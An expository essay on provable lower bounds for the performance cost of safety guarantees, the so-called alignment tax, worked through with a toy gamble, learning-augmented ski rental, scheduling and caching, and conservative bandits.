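# Are there provable lower bounds on the performance cost of safety guarantees?

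## What would a lower bound on the cost of safety have to show?

A safety guarantee is a proven property of a system over a stated set of situations. A trading program may come with a proof that it never loses more than a fixed sum, or an image classifier with a proof that no small change to a picture can alter its classification. Such guarantees rule out some behaviour, part of which might have been useful. A lower bound on the cost of a guarantee is a proof that every method in a stated class that meets the guarantee loses at least a given amount of performance. Researchers have proved theorems of this form about online algorithms, reinforcement learning, statistics, classifiers and language models. It is much less clear whether those theorems support a general claim that safe AI systems must perform worse than unsafe ones.

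### The alignment tax

AI researchers usually call this loss the "alignment tax", meaning the performance a system loses because its developers made it safe or aligned, compared with the best system without that requirement. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk for the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned system takes longer to develop because it needs extra code and testing and cannot always take the fastest route. In the Alignment Forum version, he argued that a careful project would need at least 50% longer than one that cuts every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less.

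Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the term to the research literature in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They worried that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". They compared language models with and without a long prompt of sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. With the prompt, the smaller models wrote worse code and the two largest wrote better code, which is presumably why the paper uses the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

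Later writers extended the term to several kinds of loss. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry counts developer time, extra computation and reduced performance. It calls the two extremes "No Tax", where alignment sacrifices no performance, and "Max Tax", where it sacrifices all of it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Leike also points out that one kind of loss can turn into another. For example, if an aligned model matches its unaligned rival only by answering every question twice and keeping the better answer, the loss in quality becomes a 100% tax on computation. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, still remarked that the tax had no mathematical definition.

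### Why the obvious argument is not enough

One inequality is always true. Write $\Pi$ for the set of all systems that a developer could build, $S$ for those that meet the guarantee, and $J(\pi)$ for the performance of a system $\pi$. Since $S$ is a part of $\Pi$,

$$\max_{\pi \in S} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

The best safe system never performs better than the best system overall, but this inequality does not establish how large the gap between them is. The gap is zero whenever one of the best systems is already safe. For example, a rule that keeps a delivery robot off the motorway does not slow its deliveries if the quickest route runs through side streets.

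The safety tax cannot be negative when measured against the best unrestricted system. Reports of a negative tax do not contradict this. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a language model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The model before safety training is not the best model anyone could build, so safety training may improve its score.

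The performance cost of a safety guarantee depends on how performance is scored, as a small game shows. An agent chooses once between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that yields 3 in the good world and −10, which is ruin, in the bad world. The agent cannot tell which world it is in. If the guarantee is that the payoff never falls below 0 in either world, the agent must always take the sure payoff. In the good world it then gets 1 when an unrestricted agent could have gotten 3, so the guarantee has a cost of 2. But if agents are scored by their worst payoff across the two worlds, an unrestricted agent would also take the sure payoff, and the same guarantee has no cost.

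### What the theorem has to fix

A claim that safety has a performance cost can be checked only if it specifies the guarantee, the performance measure, the set of possible worlds, the class of methods and the unit in which the cost is measured.

The guarantee has to specify what must not happen and with what probability. "Never ruin" and "ruin at most one time in twenty" can reduce performance by very different amounts. The performance measure has to be what the developer would maximise if safety were no concern. In the game above, changing this measure can change the performance loss from 2 to 0. The set of possible worlds matters because a guarantee has to hold in all of them, so excluding the bad world lets the agent gamble freely.

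A lower bound has to specify the class of methods it covers, which is easy to overlook. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) offers a formal version of the alignment tax for systems that modify themselves behind a safety gate. Its theorem caps the share of good modifications the gate can let through at a constant times a power of the risk the gate takes at that step. The theorem applies to gates that use a yes-or-no decision rule to classify each modification, so it doesn't cover developers who vet modifications in some other way.

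A lower bound has to specify how the loss is measured. The measure could be final performance, or it could be regret, which is the reward lost while learning compared with always taking the best action. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) treats these two separately, since a learner can end with an excellent decision after a long run of mistakes that lose a lot of reward. The loss can also be measured in data, computation or human supervision. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), for example, counts how often a learner has to consult a mentor.

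For a bound with all five in place, take a lemma from *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026). The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions, with a limit on the probability of a bad event. The learner may ask a simulator what happens after any action in any state. If it is to return an exactly safe policy (a rule for choosing actions) with probability at least 2/3, then in the worst case it needs at least

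$$c\,\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)\,\rho^2}$$

samples. Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the agent looks, $\rho$ is roughly the margin by which some policy can satisfy the limit, and $c$ is a constant. Halve the margin and the learner needs four times the data. All rewards in the construction are zero, so a learner with no safety requirement could return any policy without drawing a single sample. That detail is important. A task may be hard for everyone, and only the extra difficulty that the guarantee adds is a cost of safety.

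### How the proofs work

Most of these theorems use the minimax criterion, which Chen and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\text{algorithm}} \; \max_{\text{world}} \; \text{Cost}(\text{algorithm}, \text{world}).$$

The designer picks the best algorithm, and then an opponent picks the world in which that algorithm does worst. In a safety theorem, the designer can pick only algorithms that meet the guarantee.

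A proof of a lower bound on this quantity has to cover algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. The standard way is to construct two worlds that look alike to the system but call for different actions. The statistical version is Le Cam's two-point method. Suppose that any action's losses in the two worlds add up to at least $2\Delta$, so no action is good in both. Then every algorithm has an expected loss of at least $\frac{\Delta}{2}(1-D)$ in one of them, where $D$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of observations in the two worlds. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities in the two worlds. It is 0 when the worlds look identical and 1 when the system can tell them apart with certainty.

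With a safety guarantee the argument becomes lopsided. The guarantee restricts what the system does in the bad world, and because the good world looks similar, the system has to be cautious there too. In the game, suppose that the agent may now risk ruin with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and that it sees some evidence before it chooses. Its choice depends only on that evidence, so it can gamble in the good world with probability at most $\varepsilon + D$. Each unit of that probability is worth 2. Hence

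$$\text{cost in the good world} \;\ge\; 2\,(1-\varepsilon-D).$$

With no evidence and no tolerance for ruin, this equals 2, as in the original game. The derivation makes no assumptions about how the agent reasons or how much computing power it has.

A lower bound is tight if some known method matches it, exactly or up to constants or logarithms. If the agent has a detector that identifies the world correctly 95% of the time, which makes $D$ equal to 0.9, and may risk ruin with probability 5%, the bound is 0.1. An agent that gambles exactly when the detector indicates the good world earns 2.9 on average in the good world, a loss of 0.1, so the bound is tight. If ruin is forbidden altogether, the bound is still correct but far too low. It gives 0.2, while the true cost is 2, because the detector misreads the bad world 5% of the time and the agent can therefore never act on it.

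Plotting the best achievable payoff in the good world against the permitted risk of ruin gives a Pareto frontier, the set of combinations where neither safety nor performance can be improved without reducing the other. A single figure for the alignment tax describes only one point on such a curve. Without the detector, the frontier is a straight line, and each percentage point of risk raises the payoff by 0.02. With the detector, each of the first five percentage points raises it by 0.38, and the rest add almost nothing.

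Studying individual methods cannot establish a lower bound, because even if ten training methods all lose performance, an eleventh might not. The measured losses in language models are evidence of this limited kind. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, treat the loss as inevitable, whereas *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, finds that the evidence does not justify "an assumption of unavoidable utility loss". The second view seems right insofar as the first has not been proved. A single method that loses nothing would refute a claim of necessary loss, provided that it meets the same guarantee in the same worlds. An analysis such as *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proves that the safety part of one training procedure does not, to a first approximation, harm reasoning, gives only an upper bound on the loss from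 that procedure.

### When the cost belongs to the model

A correct theorem can still mislead if the performance loss comes from an assumption that real systems need not satisfy. A tradeoff is a modelling artefact if changing an assumption removes the tradeoff but preserves the guarantee. Five such changes are worth trying on every result.

The first is to replace the worst case by an average. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) calls worst-case analysis "a specific modeling choice" and compares its picture of data to Murphy's law. The simplex method, a standard procedure for optimisation under linear constraints, takes exponential time on contrived inputs but is fast on practically all others. Lower bounds that hold for every algorithm can also depend on contrived inputs. *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS* (Dey, Dufoulon and colleagues,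 2026) studies a coordination task on networks of $n$ computers. On some specially built networks, every algorithm needs about $\log n/\log\log n$ rounds of messages. If on the order of $n\log n$ random links are added to any network, about $\sqrt{\log n}$ rounds are enough. But if the constant in front of $n\log n$ is sufficiently small, the random links do not help at all on some networks. So it is useful to ask how much randomness it takes to remove a bound.

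In the game, the average loss from the strict guarantee depends on how likely the bad world is. If the bad world has a 1% chance, the gamble is worth 2.87 on average, and the guarantee lowers the average payoff by 1.87. If the chance is 20%, the gamble is worth only 0.4, so an unrestricted agent would decline it too and the guarantee loses nothing. The objection is also weaker for some safety problems. Roughgarden makes an exception for security, where an opponent may be searching for the worst input, and some safety problems involve such an opponent.

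The amount of information available is another thing to vary. A perfect detector would remove the whole cost in the game under the strictest guarantee. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) describes a real case in which a learner must keep its regret against one trusted action below a constant. If the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, its regret against other actions grows in proportion to time in the worst case. That impossibility result no longer applies if the learner also sees the payoffs the other actions would have produced.

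Allowing a wider range of methods may also reduce the loss of payoff. If the agent can divide its stake, it can put one eleventh on the gamble and still never finish below zero. This raises its payoff in the good world only from 1 to about 1.18, so most of the loss remains. If the agent can instead ask someone who knows which world it is in, one question eliminates the loss.

Weakening the guarantee slightly is a different sort of check, because a cost that disappears this way was not strictly an artefact. It came from requiring the last small increment of certainty. In the game without a detector, a 5% tolerance for ruin lowers the cost only from 2 to 1.9. With the 95% detector, the same tolerance lowers it from 2 to 0.1. Neither the detector nor the tolerance achieves much alone, so it is worth trying changes in combination.

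Finally, more data can reduce the cost. Suppose the agent is allowed a 1% probability of ruin. With one reading of the detector, the cost is 1.62. With three independent readings, the agent can follow the majority, which is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and the cost drops below 0.02. The loss of payoff was mostly due to having too few readings, so the cost of the guarantee is better measured in data. If the guarantee allows no chance of ruin at all, no finite number of readings helps, since every reading could be wrong at once. And if the agent can only get a reading by taking the gamble, it cannot collect the data without breaking the guarantee.

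## How much must an algorithm give up to be protected against a wrong prediction?

Some of the clearest lower bounds concern algorithms that receive a prediction and cannot check it before acting. An online algorithm must decide while its input is still arriving. Researchers usually judge it by its competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio of its cost to that of an optimal algorithm that knew the whole input from the start. A competitive ratio of 2 means that its cost is never more than twice the optimal cost.

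The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for $B$, without knowing how many days the season will last. A company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to pay for cloud servers on demand or reserve them for a year. If the season lasts $x$ days, the best possible cost is the smaller of $x$ and $B$. A skier with no information can rent for $B-1$ days and buy on day $B$, which never costs more than twice the best possible cost. For large $B$, no other fixed purchase day has a lower worst-case ratio of the skier's cost to the best possible cost.

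Now suppose a machine-learning model predicts a season of $y$ days. The skier could trust it, buying on the first day if $y$ is at least $B$ and renting throughout otherwise. If the prediction is right, the skier spends as little as possible. But if the model predicts 50 days and the season keeps going, the rent grows without limit.

The consistency $\beta$ of such a rule is the worst ratio of its cost to the best possible cost when the prediction is correct, and its prediction robustness $\gamma$ is the worst ratio when the prediction may be arbitrarily wrong. Lower is better for both. Prediction robustness is the safety guarantee here, since it limits the skier's cost for every prediction and every season. The trusting rule has a consistency of 1, so any amount by which $\beta$ exceeds 1 is performance given up for the guarantee.

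Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, first presented in 2018, gave a compromise between trusting the prediction and ignoring it. The skier picks a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the prediction is at least $B$, the skier buys at the start of day $\lambda B$, and otherwise at the start of day $B/\lambda$, rounding up in both cases. This rule has a consistency of at most $1+\lambda$ and a prediction robustness of at most $1+1/\lambda$. With $B=100$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the skier buys on day 20 or day 500. If the model correctly predicts a long season, the skier pays 119 instead of 100. The worst outcome is a season of 500 days or more that the model predicted would be short, which costs 599 instead of 100.

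### Why no fixed purchase day does better

Wei and Zhang (2020) proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no deterministic rule can reduce the extra 20% without weakening the guarantee. When $B$ is large, any deterministic algorithm with a consistency of $1+\lambda$ has a robustness of at least $1+1/\lambda$. Two earlier papers also contain this result.

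The proof compares two seasons that are identical until the day the skier buys. With $B=100$, $\lambda=0.2$ and a prediction of 1,000 days, the best cost is 100 if the prediction is correct, so the skier may spend at most 120. Renting throughout would cost 1,000, and buying on day $t$ costs $t-1$ in rent plus 100, so the skier has to buy by day 21. But a deterministic skier's purchase day depends only on the price and the prediction, so an opponent can calculate it and end the season that day. A skier who buys on day 21 has then paid 120 for a season that would have cost 21 to rent, a ratio of about 5.7. Buying earlier makes the ratio worse. A skier who buys on day 10 can end up paying 109 instead of 10.

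In general, consistency requires $t \le \lambda B+1$, and ending the season on day $t$ gives

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{t+B-1}{t} \;\ge\; 1+\frac{B-1}{\lambda B+1},$$

which approaches $1+1/\lambda$ as $B$ grows. The rule of Kumar and colleagues therefore matches the bound apart from rounding. The Pareto frontier has a simple form for large $B$:

$$(\beta-1)(\gamma-1) = 1.$$

A skier who wants the best possible worst-case guarantee, $\gamma=2$, must accept $\beta=2$, so even a correct prediction does not improve that guarantee.

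### Random purchase days

The opponent in this proof knows the purchase day in advance. A skier can prevent that by choosing the day at random, with the limits $\beta$ and $\gamma$ now applying to the expected cost. Wei and Zhang proved that every such algorithm satisfies

$$\beta \;\ge\; \gamma\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma-1}\right).$$

The bound is about 1.39 at $\gamma=2$ and about 1.22 at $\gamma=3$. For large $B$, a randomized rule from Kumar and colleagues essentially matches it.

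| Prediction robustness $\gamma$ | Lowest $\beta$ with a fixed purchase day | Lowest $\beta$ with a random purchase day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 11 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

In their proof, Wei and Zhang write the problem as a linear program, a set of linear conditions on unknown quantities. The unknowns are the probabilities of buying on each day, which have to add up to 1. The expected cost has to be at most $\beta$ times the best cost if the prediction is correct, and at most $\gamma$ times the best cost for every possible season. The program has nothing to maximise, and an algorithm with the desired $\beta$ and $\gamma$ exists exactly when some set of probabilities meets all the conditions.

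A continuous version shows where the logarithm comes from. Measure both time and money in units of $B$, so that buying costs 1, and let $P(x)$ be the probability that the skier has bought by time $x$. A season of length $x \le 1$ costs $x$ in rent, plus the purchase price with probability $P(x)$, minus the rent saved after buying. The guarantee therefore requires

$$x + P(x) - \int_0^x P(s)\,ds \;\le\; \gamma x.$$

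To do well in a long season, the skier should buy as early as this condition permits. $P$ can grow no faster than $P(x)=(\gamma-1)(e^x-1)$, which reaches 1 at time $x^*=\ln(1+\frac{1}{\gamma-1})$. By then the expected cost is $\gamma x^*$, and the skier pays nothing afterwards. The lowest possible cost of a long season is 1, so $\gamma x^*$ is the lowest achievable consistency.

Randomization cuts the extra cost by more than half in every row of the table, but its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee covers only the average over the skier's coin tosses, so an unlucky skier may pay more than $\gamma$ times the best cost. If the limit has to hold on every run, randomization does not help, because each run has a fixed purchase day and the deterministic bound applies to it.

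### Scheduling and vertex cover

Wei and Zhang proved a second tradeoff for scheduling. One machine has to complete $n$ jobs and learns the length of a job only when it finishes, though it may interrupt a job and return to it. The aim is to minimise the sum of the completion times. Without predictions, giving every unfinished job an equal share of the machine achieves a ratio of $2-\frac{2}{n+1}$, the best possible for a deterministic algorithm. With predicted job lengths, any algorithm with a consistency of $1+\lambda$ has

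$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{2n\,\bigl(1+(n+1)\lambda\bigr)}{2+(n+1)(n+2)\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ this equals $n$. For example, suppose the model predicts one hour for every job. A perfectly consistent scheduler then has to finish the first job before it starts the second. If the first job does take an hour but the others take only a moment, every job finishes after about an hour, for a total of about $n$ hours. Running the short jobs first would have reduced the total to about one hour.

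Wei and Zhang found the exact trade-off for two jobs. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1/3, an algorithm with a consistency of $1+\lambda$ can achieve a prediction robustness of $1+\frac{1}{1+6\lambda}$, but no lower. Allowing a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1 when the predictions are right lowers the worst-case ratio from 2 to 1.625.

When there are many jobs, the theorem is much less informative. With 100 jobs and a consistency of 1.1, it proves only that $\gamma$ is at least 2.15, barely above the 1.98 achievable without predictions. The scheduling algorithm of Kumar and colleagues has a guarantee of 12 at that consistency. The two results leave open how much of the gap between 2.15 and 12 a better algorithm could close.

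The ski-rental frontier extends to a broader problem, studied in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (Lu, Ren and Liu, 2026). The points of a network arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must select points so that every link has at least one selected end. It cannot undo a selection. One application is placing monitoring devices on a road network. Each point has a price, and when a point arrives, a prediction recommends selecting either that point or all its neighbours. Ski rental is the special case of a star-shaped network, where selecting the centre corresponds to buying and selecting each outer point corresponds to renting for a day.

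Ski rental is a special case, so the general problem cannot have a better tradeoff. Lu and colleagues matched the deterministic ski-rental tradeoff with an algorithm that achieves $1+\lambda$ and $1+1/\lambda$ on any network. Their randomized algorithm matches the randomized ski-rental tradeoff on bipartite networks, where every link joins a point known in advance to a newly arriving one. They measure consistency against the cost of following the advice, so the consistency guarantee holds even if the advice is mediocre.

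### Caching: a case where protection is cheap

In caching, an algorithm can have the same kind of guarantee while giving up almost nothing. A computer keeps $k$ pages of data in fast memory. When a program requests any other page, the computer has to fetch it, which counts as a miss, and evict a page to make room. The best page to evict is the one whose next request is furthest in the future, which an online algorithm can only predict. Without predictions, no randomized online algorithm has a competitive ratio below $H_k = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$, or roughly $\ln k$.

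Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, found that blindly following the predictions can perform very badly even if their average error is small. Their modified algorithm has a competitive ratio of about 2 when the predictions are accurate, and the ratio never exceeds a constant times $\log k$, where $k$ is the cache size, however wrong they are. No algorithm without predictions can guarantee a ratio of lower order than $\log k$, so protection against wrong predictions worsens the ratio by only a constant factor.

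Later work reduced even those. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called GUARD with a consistency of exactly 1 and a prediction robustness of $2H_k+2$. For a cache of 1,000 pages, that robustness is about 17, while the lowest possible is 7.5. GUARD follows the predictions until a program requests a page that GUARD evicted earlier in the same phase. This never happens if the predictions are perfect. When it does happen, GUARD protects that page until the next phase and evicts a randomly chosen old page instead.

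Earlier caching methods all sacrificed performance or required more computation. One had a worst-case limit of $2H_k+4$ but could make up to four times the necessary number of misses even with perfect predictions. Another made no extra misses but recomputed the optimal solution after every miss, so its total computation grew faster than the square of the number of requests. GUARD avoids both drawbacks, which shows that protection in caching does not always require one of them.

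Caching probably differs from ski rental because each caching error is small and can be detected early enough for the algorithm to adjust. A bad eviction causes one miss, and that miss is evidence that the prediction was wrong. A skier who buys too early learns of the mistake only when the season ends, too late to recover the purchase price.

### Predictions that carry their own uncertainty

A prediction of "1,000 days" gives the skier no idea how far to trust it. In *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025) replace it with a probability $v$ that the season will last longer than $B$ days. They assume the predictor is calibrated, meaning that among the seasons it gives a probability of 80%, 80% last longer than $B$ days.

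Their skier rents for $B$ days before buying if $v$ is at most 0.8, and otherwise rents for $B\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$ days. The expected ratio is then at most

$$1+\min\{v,\;2\sqrt{v(1-v)}\},$$

and no deterministic rule can improve on this for calibrated predictors in general. The bound is never above 1.8, and it equals 1 if the predictor is certain. So a skier gets perfect consistency together with an average ratio better than the 2 that is possible without predictions.

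This is consistent with the ski-rental theorem because the guarantee now limits the average ratio instead of the ratio in every season. At $v=0.99$ and $B=100$, the skier buys after about 10 days. The average ratio is at most 1.2, but in the rare season that ends just after the purchase, the skier pays 11 times the best cost. As $v$ approaches 1, that worst ratio grows without limit. Shen and colleagues point out that a user can restore a worst-case limit by running the rule as if the predictor were less well calibrated than it is, but this worsens average performance.

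*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) lets the model predict a probability distribution over season lengths. The model can then forecast "either 2 days or 200", which no single number can convey. The paper measures the skier's loss as the difference in cost from the best policy for the true distribution, rather than as a ratio.

The tradeoff for deterministic rules disappears when loss is measured as a difference instead of a ratio. With a single-number prediction and $B=100$, suppose the skier buys on the first day if the prediction is at least 100, and otherwise rents for 99 days and buys on day 100. The skier loses nothing if the prediction is right and at most 99 if it is wrong, and no fixed purchase day has a smaller worst-case loss. The theorem of Wei and Zhang depends on ratios, under which a loss of 99 counts far more in a one-day season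 than in a 21-day season.

When the forecast is a probability distribution, the tradeoff returns even if loss is measured as a difference. Cui and Dinitz proved that any algorithm, randomized or not, whose loss is at most of order $\sqrt B$ when the forecast is exactly right must have a loss of order at least $B\log B$ for some wrong forecasts. They also give an algorithm that matches both bounds. A skier who ignores the forecast and buys on the first day never loses more than $B$, so achieving the $\sqrt B$ bound raises the worst-case loss by a factor of order $\log B$.

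If a forecast implies that the skier should always expect another $B/2$ days, however long the season has already lasted, then renting is always better than buying. A skier who plans to buy on day $s$ anyway loses $B/2$ with probability about $e^{-2s/B}$, the chance that the season lasts that long. To keep the expected loss to the order of $\sqrt B$, the skier must keep renting until roughly day $\frac{B}{4}\ln B$. If the forecast was wrong and the season goes on indefinitely, all of that rent is wasted.

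The difficulty here too is that the skier doesn't know how accurate the forecast is. Cui and Dinitz note that protection becomes almost trivial if the skier knows how far the forecast can be from the truth. The skier calculates the largest loss that an error of that size could cause and buys on the first day if that loss exceeds $B$.

### Predictions that are almost right

Consistency applies only to predictions that are exactly correct, which real predictions rarely are. *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021), which derives an optimal tradeoff between consistency and robustness for currency trading, identifies as a limitation that these measures cover only perfect and completely wrong predictions.

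In *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues study a trader who has a prediction of the highest exchange rate and converts a sum of money bit by bit as rates appear. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the prediction can reduce the performance of every Pareto-optimal algorithm to its worst-case guarantee. They call such algorithms brittle. A brittle algorithm may do worse in practice than the best algorithm that uses no prediction.

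In one search problem, a searcher on an infinite road has a prediction of where a target is. One Pareto-optimal strategy walks at most 3 times the target's distance if the prediction is correct and at most 9 times otherwise. It turns back at the predicted spot, so if the target is one step further on, the searcher first makes a long trip in the other direction and walks nearly 9 times the target's distance. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) lets the searcher overshoot the predicted spot by a random distance. With an average overshoot of 10%, the bound for a correct prediction rises from 3 to 3.2, but with a 1% error the expected distance walked is now at most 4.4 times the target's distance, and the limit of 9 still holds. Protecting against small errors therefore weakens the guarantee for a correct prediction, a tradeoff the usual Pareto frontier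 leaves out.

Brittleness is not universal, however. In one-max search, where a seller sees prices one at a time and must accept one, *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) gives a family of Pareto-optimal algorithms that range from brittle to smooth. In ski rental, Benomar and Perchet kept both the $1+\lambda$ and $1+1/\lambda$ guarantees while varying how fast performance declines as the error grows, though the smoother versions had a worse bound on average cost. For trading, Elenter and colleagues give an algorithm that lets the user specify the worst acceptable ratio for each size of error and determines whether any strategy can meet those limits.

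### What the all-inputs requirement contributes

In ski rental, protection against a wrong prediction adds to the cost only because the season might end soon after the skier buys. With $B=100$ and a guarantee of $\gamma=6$, the skier can't buy on the first day because the season might end within 16 days. If the skier knows that every season lasts at least 17 days, buying at once costs 100 and the best possible cost is at least 17, so the ratio is below 5.9. The guarantee then adds nothing to the cost when the prediction is correct. The same is true if the guarantee may fail 5% of the time and fewer than 5% of the seasons forecast to be long end within 16 days.

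Averaging the performance but not the guarantee has a much smaller effect. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) fixes a limit $\gamma$ that must hold for every season, then looks for the purchase day with the best performance across the range of possible prediction errors. One of its criteria is the average gap to an ideal skier who knows the season's length but must still choose a purchase day that would respect the limit in every other season. Another is the expected cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, where the user can set the fraction to give anything from the plain average to the worst case.

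These criteria help to choose among the permitted purchase days, but the limit alone determines which days are permitted. With $\gamma=6$ and $B=100$, the skier has to buy between day 20 and day 500. Even the ideal skier of Angelopoulos and colleagues pays 20% more than necessary in every season of 120 days or longer. The extra cost can be small on average if long seasons are rare, but better predictions cannot remove it.

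Requiring a guarantee to hold for every input does not by itself force a large loss in performance, since GUARD also meets its limit for every sequence of requests and loses nothing when the predictions are right. In ski rental, the requirement causes a large loss because one irreversible purchase has to suit both a season that ends tomorrow and one that lasts for years.

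## What does it cost never to fall far below a trusted default while learning?

Unlike a skier who buys too early, an agent that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times can try an option briefly and go back to one it trusts. Suppose a company earns a steady income from its current web page and has four new designs that might earn more. It can only find out by showing them to visitors, but its total income must never fall more than 10% below what the current page would have earned. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied how much a limit like this adds to the income lost while learning.

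They use the multi-armed bandit, a simple model of learning by trial and error. The learner has a default action with mean reward $\mu_0$ and $K$ alternatives with unknown means between 0 and 1. In each of $n$ rounds it picks one action and sees a noisy reward for that action only. Its regret is

$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{I_t},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the highest mean and $I_t$ is the action in round $t$. The conservative constraint requires

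$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

for every $t$ up to $n$. The company's limit corresponds to $\alpha=0.1$.

The safety budget is the left side minus the right. Each round of the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and each round of alternative $i$ changes it by $\mu_i-(1-\alpha)\mu_0$. With $\mu_0=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a round of the default adds 0.05, and a round of a design that earns nothing subtracts 0.45. So nine visitors must see the old page before the company can show one visitor a design that may earn nothing.

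### Saving first, or saving as needed

The obvious method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the default until the budget is large enough to cover all the regret a standard learning algorithm might incur by round $n$. That regret is of order $\sqrt{Kn}$, so building the budget takes about $\sqrt{Kn}/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds. With four designs and 10,000 visitors, this is 4,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. If one of the new designs is much better than the old page, the company loses income in every one of those rounds. BudgetFirst therefore multiplies the ordinary regret by up to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 here.

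Their better method, Conservative UCB, saves only when it has to. It keeps a range of plausible means for each action and proposes the action whose range reaches highest, as the standard UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm does. It then works out what the budget would be after that choice if the mean of every alternative were at the bottom of its range. If the result is not negative, it plays the proposed action, and otherwise it plays the default. With high probability it meets the constraint in every round, and its regret is of order

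$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The penalty for safety is now an additional term instead of a multiple of the learning cost.

This comparison makes saving first look worse than it is. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, traced the multiplicative penalty to an overestimate of the savings needed. Let $\Delta_0$ be the amount by which the best action beats the default, and suppose that a standard algorithm's regret after $t$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt t$, with $C$ about $\sqrt K$. Its shortfall against the constraint is then at most

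$$C\sqrt t-(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)\,t,$$

which never exceeds $\frac{C^2}{4(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}$, however long the run. If the best design is better than the old page by 0.1, a budget of about 6.7 is enough, and the company can save it in 133 rounds instead of 4,000. This calculation needs $\Delta_0$, which a company would rarely know in advance, but Yang and colleagues also give an algorithm with a regret bound of the same order that does not need it.

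### How much of the penalty is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound for every algorithm whose expected total reward is at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 n$ whatever the alternatives are worth. If the noise is normal with variance 1, some set of means forces an expected regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{c\,\alpha\mu_0},\;\sqrt{\frac{Kn}{c}}\right\},$$

where the constant $c$ is $16e+8$, or about 51.5. The first term comes from the constraint and the second is an ordinary cost of learning, which a learner with no constraint also has to pay. For the company, with $K=4$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\mu_0=0.5$, the bound works out as follows.

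| $\alpha$ | Total loss the constraint permits, $\alpha\mu_0 n$ | Safety term | Ordinary term | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 1.6 | 28 | 28 |
| 1% | 50 | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 31 | 28 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 155 | 28 | 155 |

The safety term exceeds the ordinary one only when $\alpha$ is below roughly 0.6%. The theorem also requires both $\mu_0$ and $1-\mu_0$ to be at least $\max\{\frac{1}{2\sqrt\alpha},\sqrt{e+\frac12}\}\sqrt{K/n}$. This threshold is 0.036 in the first row and 0.32 in the last, so a default worth 0.5 meets the condition in every row. It would fail the condition for $\alpha$ below 0.04%.

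For the company's actual limit of 10%, then, the theorem does not prove that safety worsens performance, because the larger term is the one that applies without the constraint. The true penalty could still be well above 1.6, because the upper and lower bounds match only in how they scale. In one simulation, Wu and colleagues used these same values of $K$, $n$ and $\mu_0$, with one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4. At $\alpha=0.1$, using the simplest of their formulas for $L$, their upper bound on the penalty is about 23,000, while a learner that never left the default would lose only 1,000.

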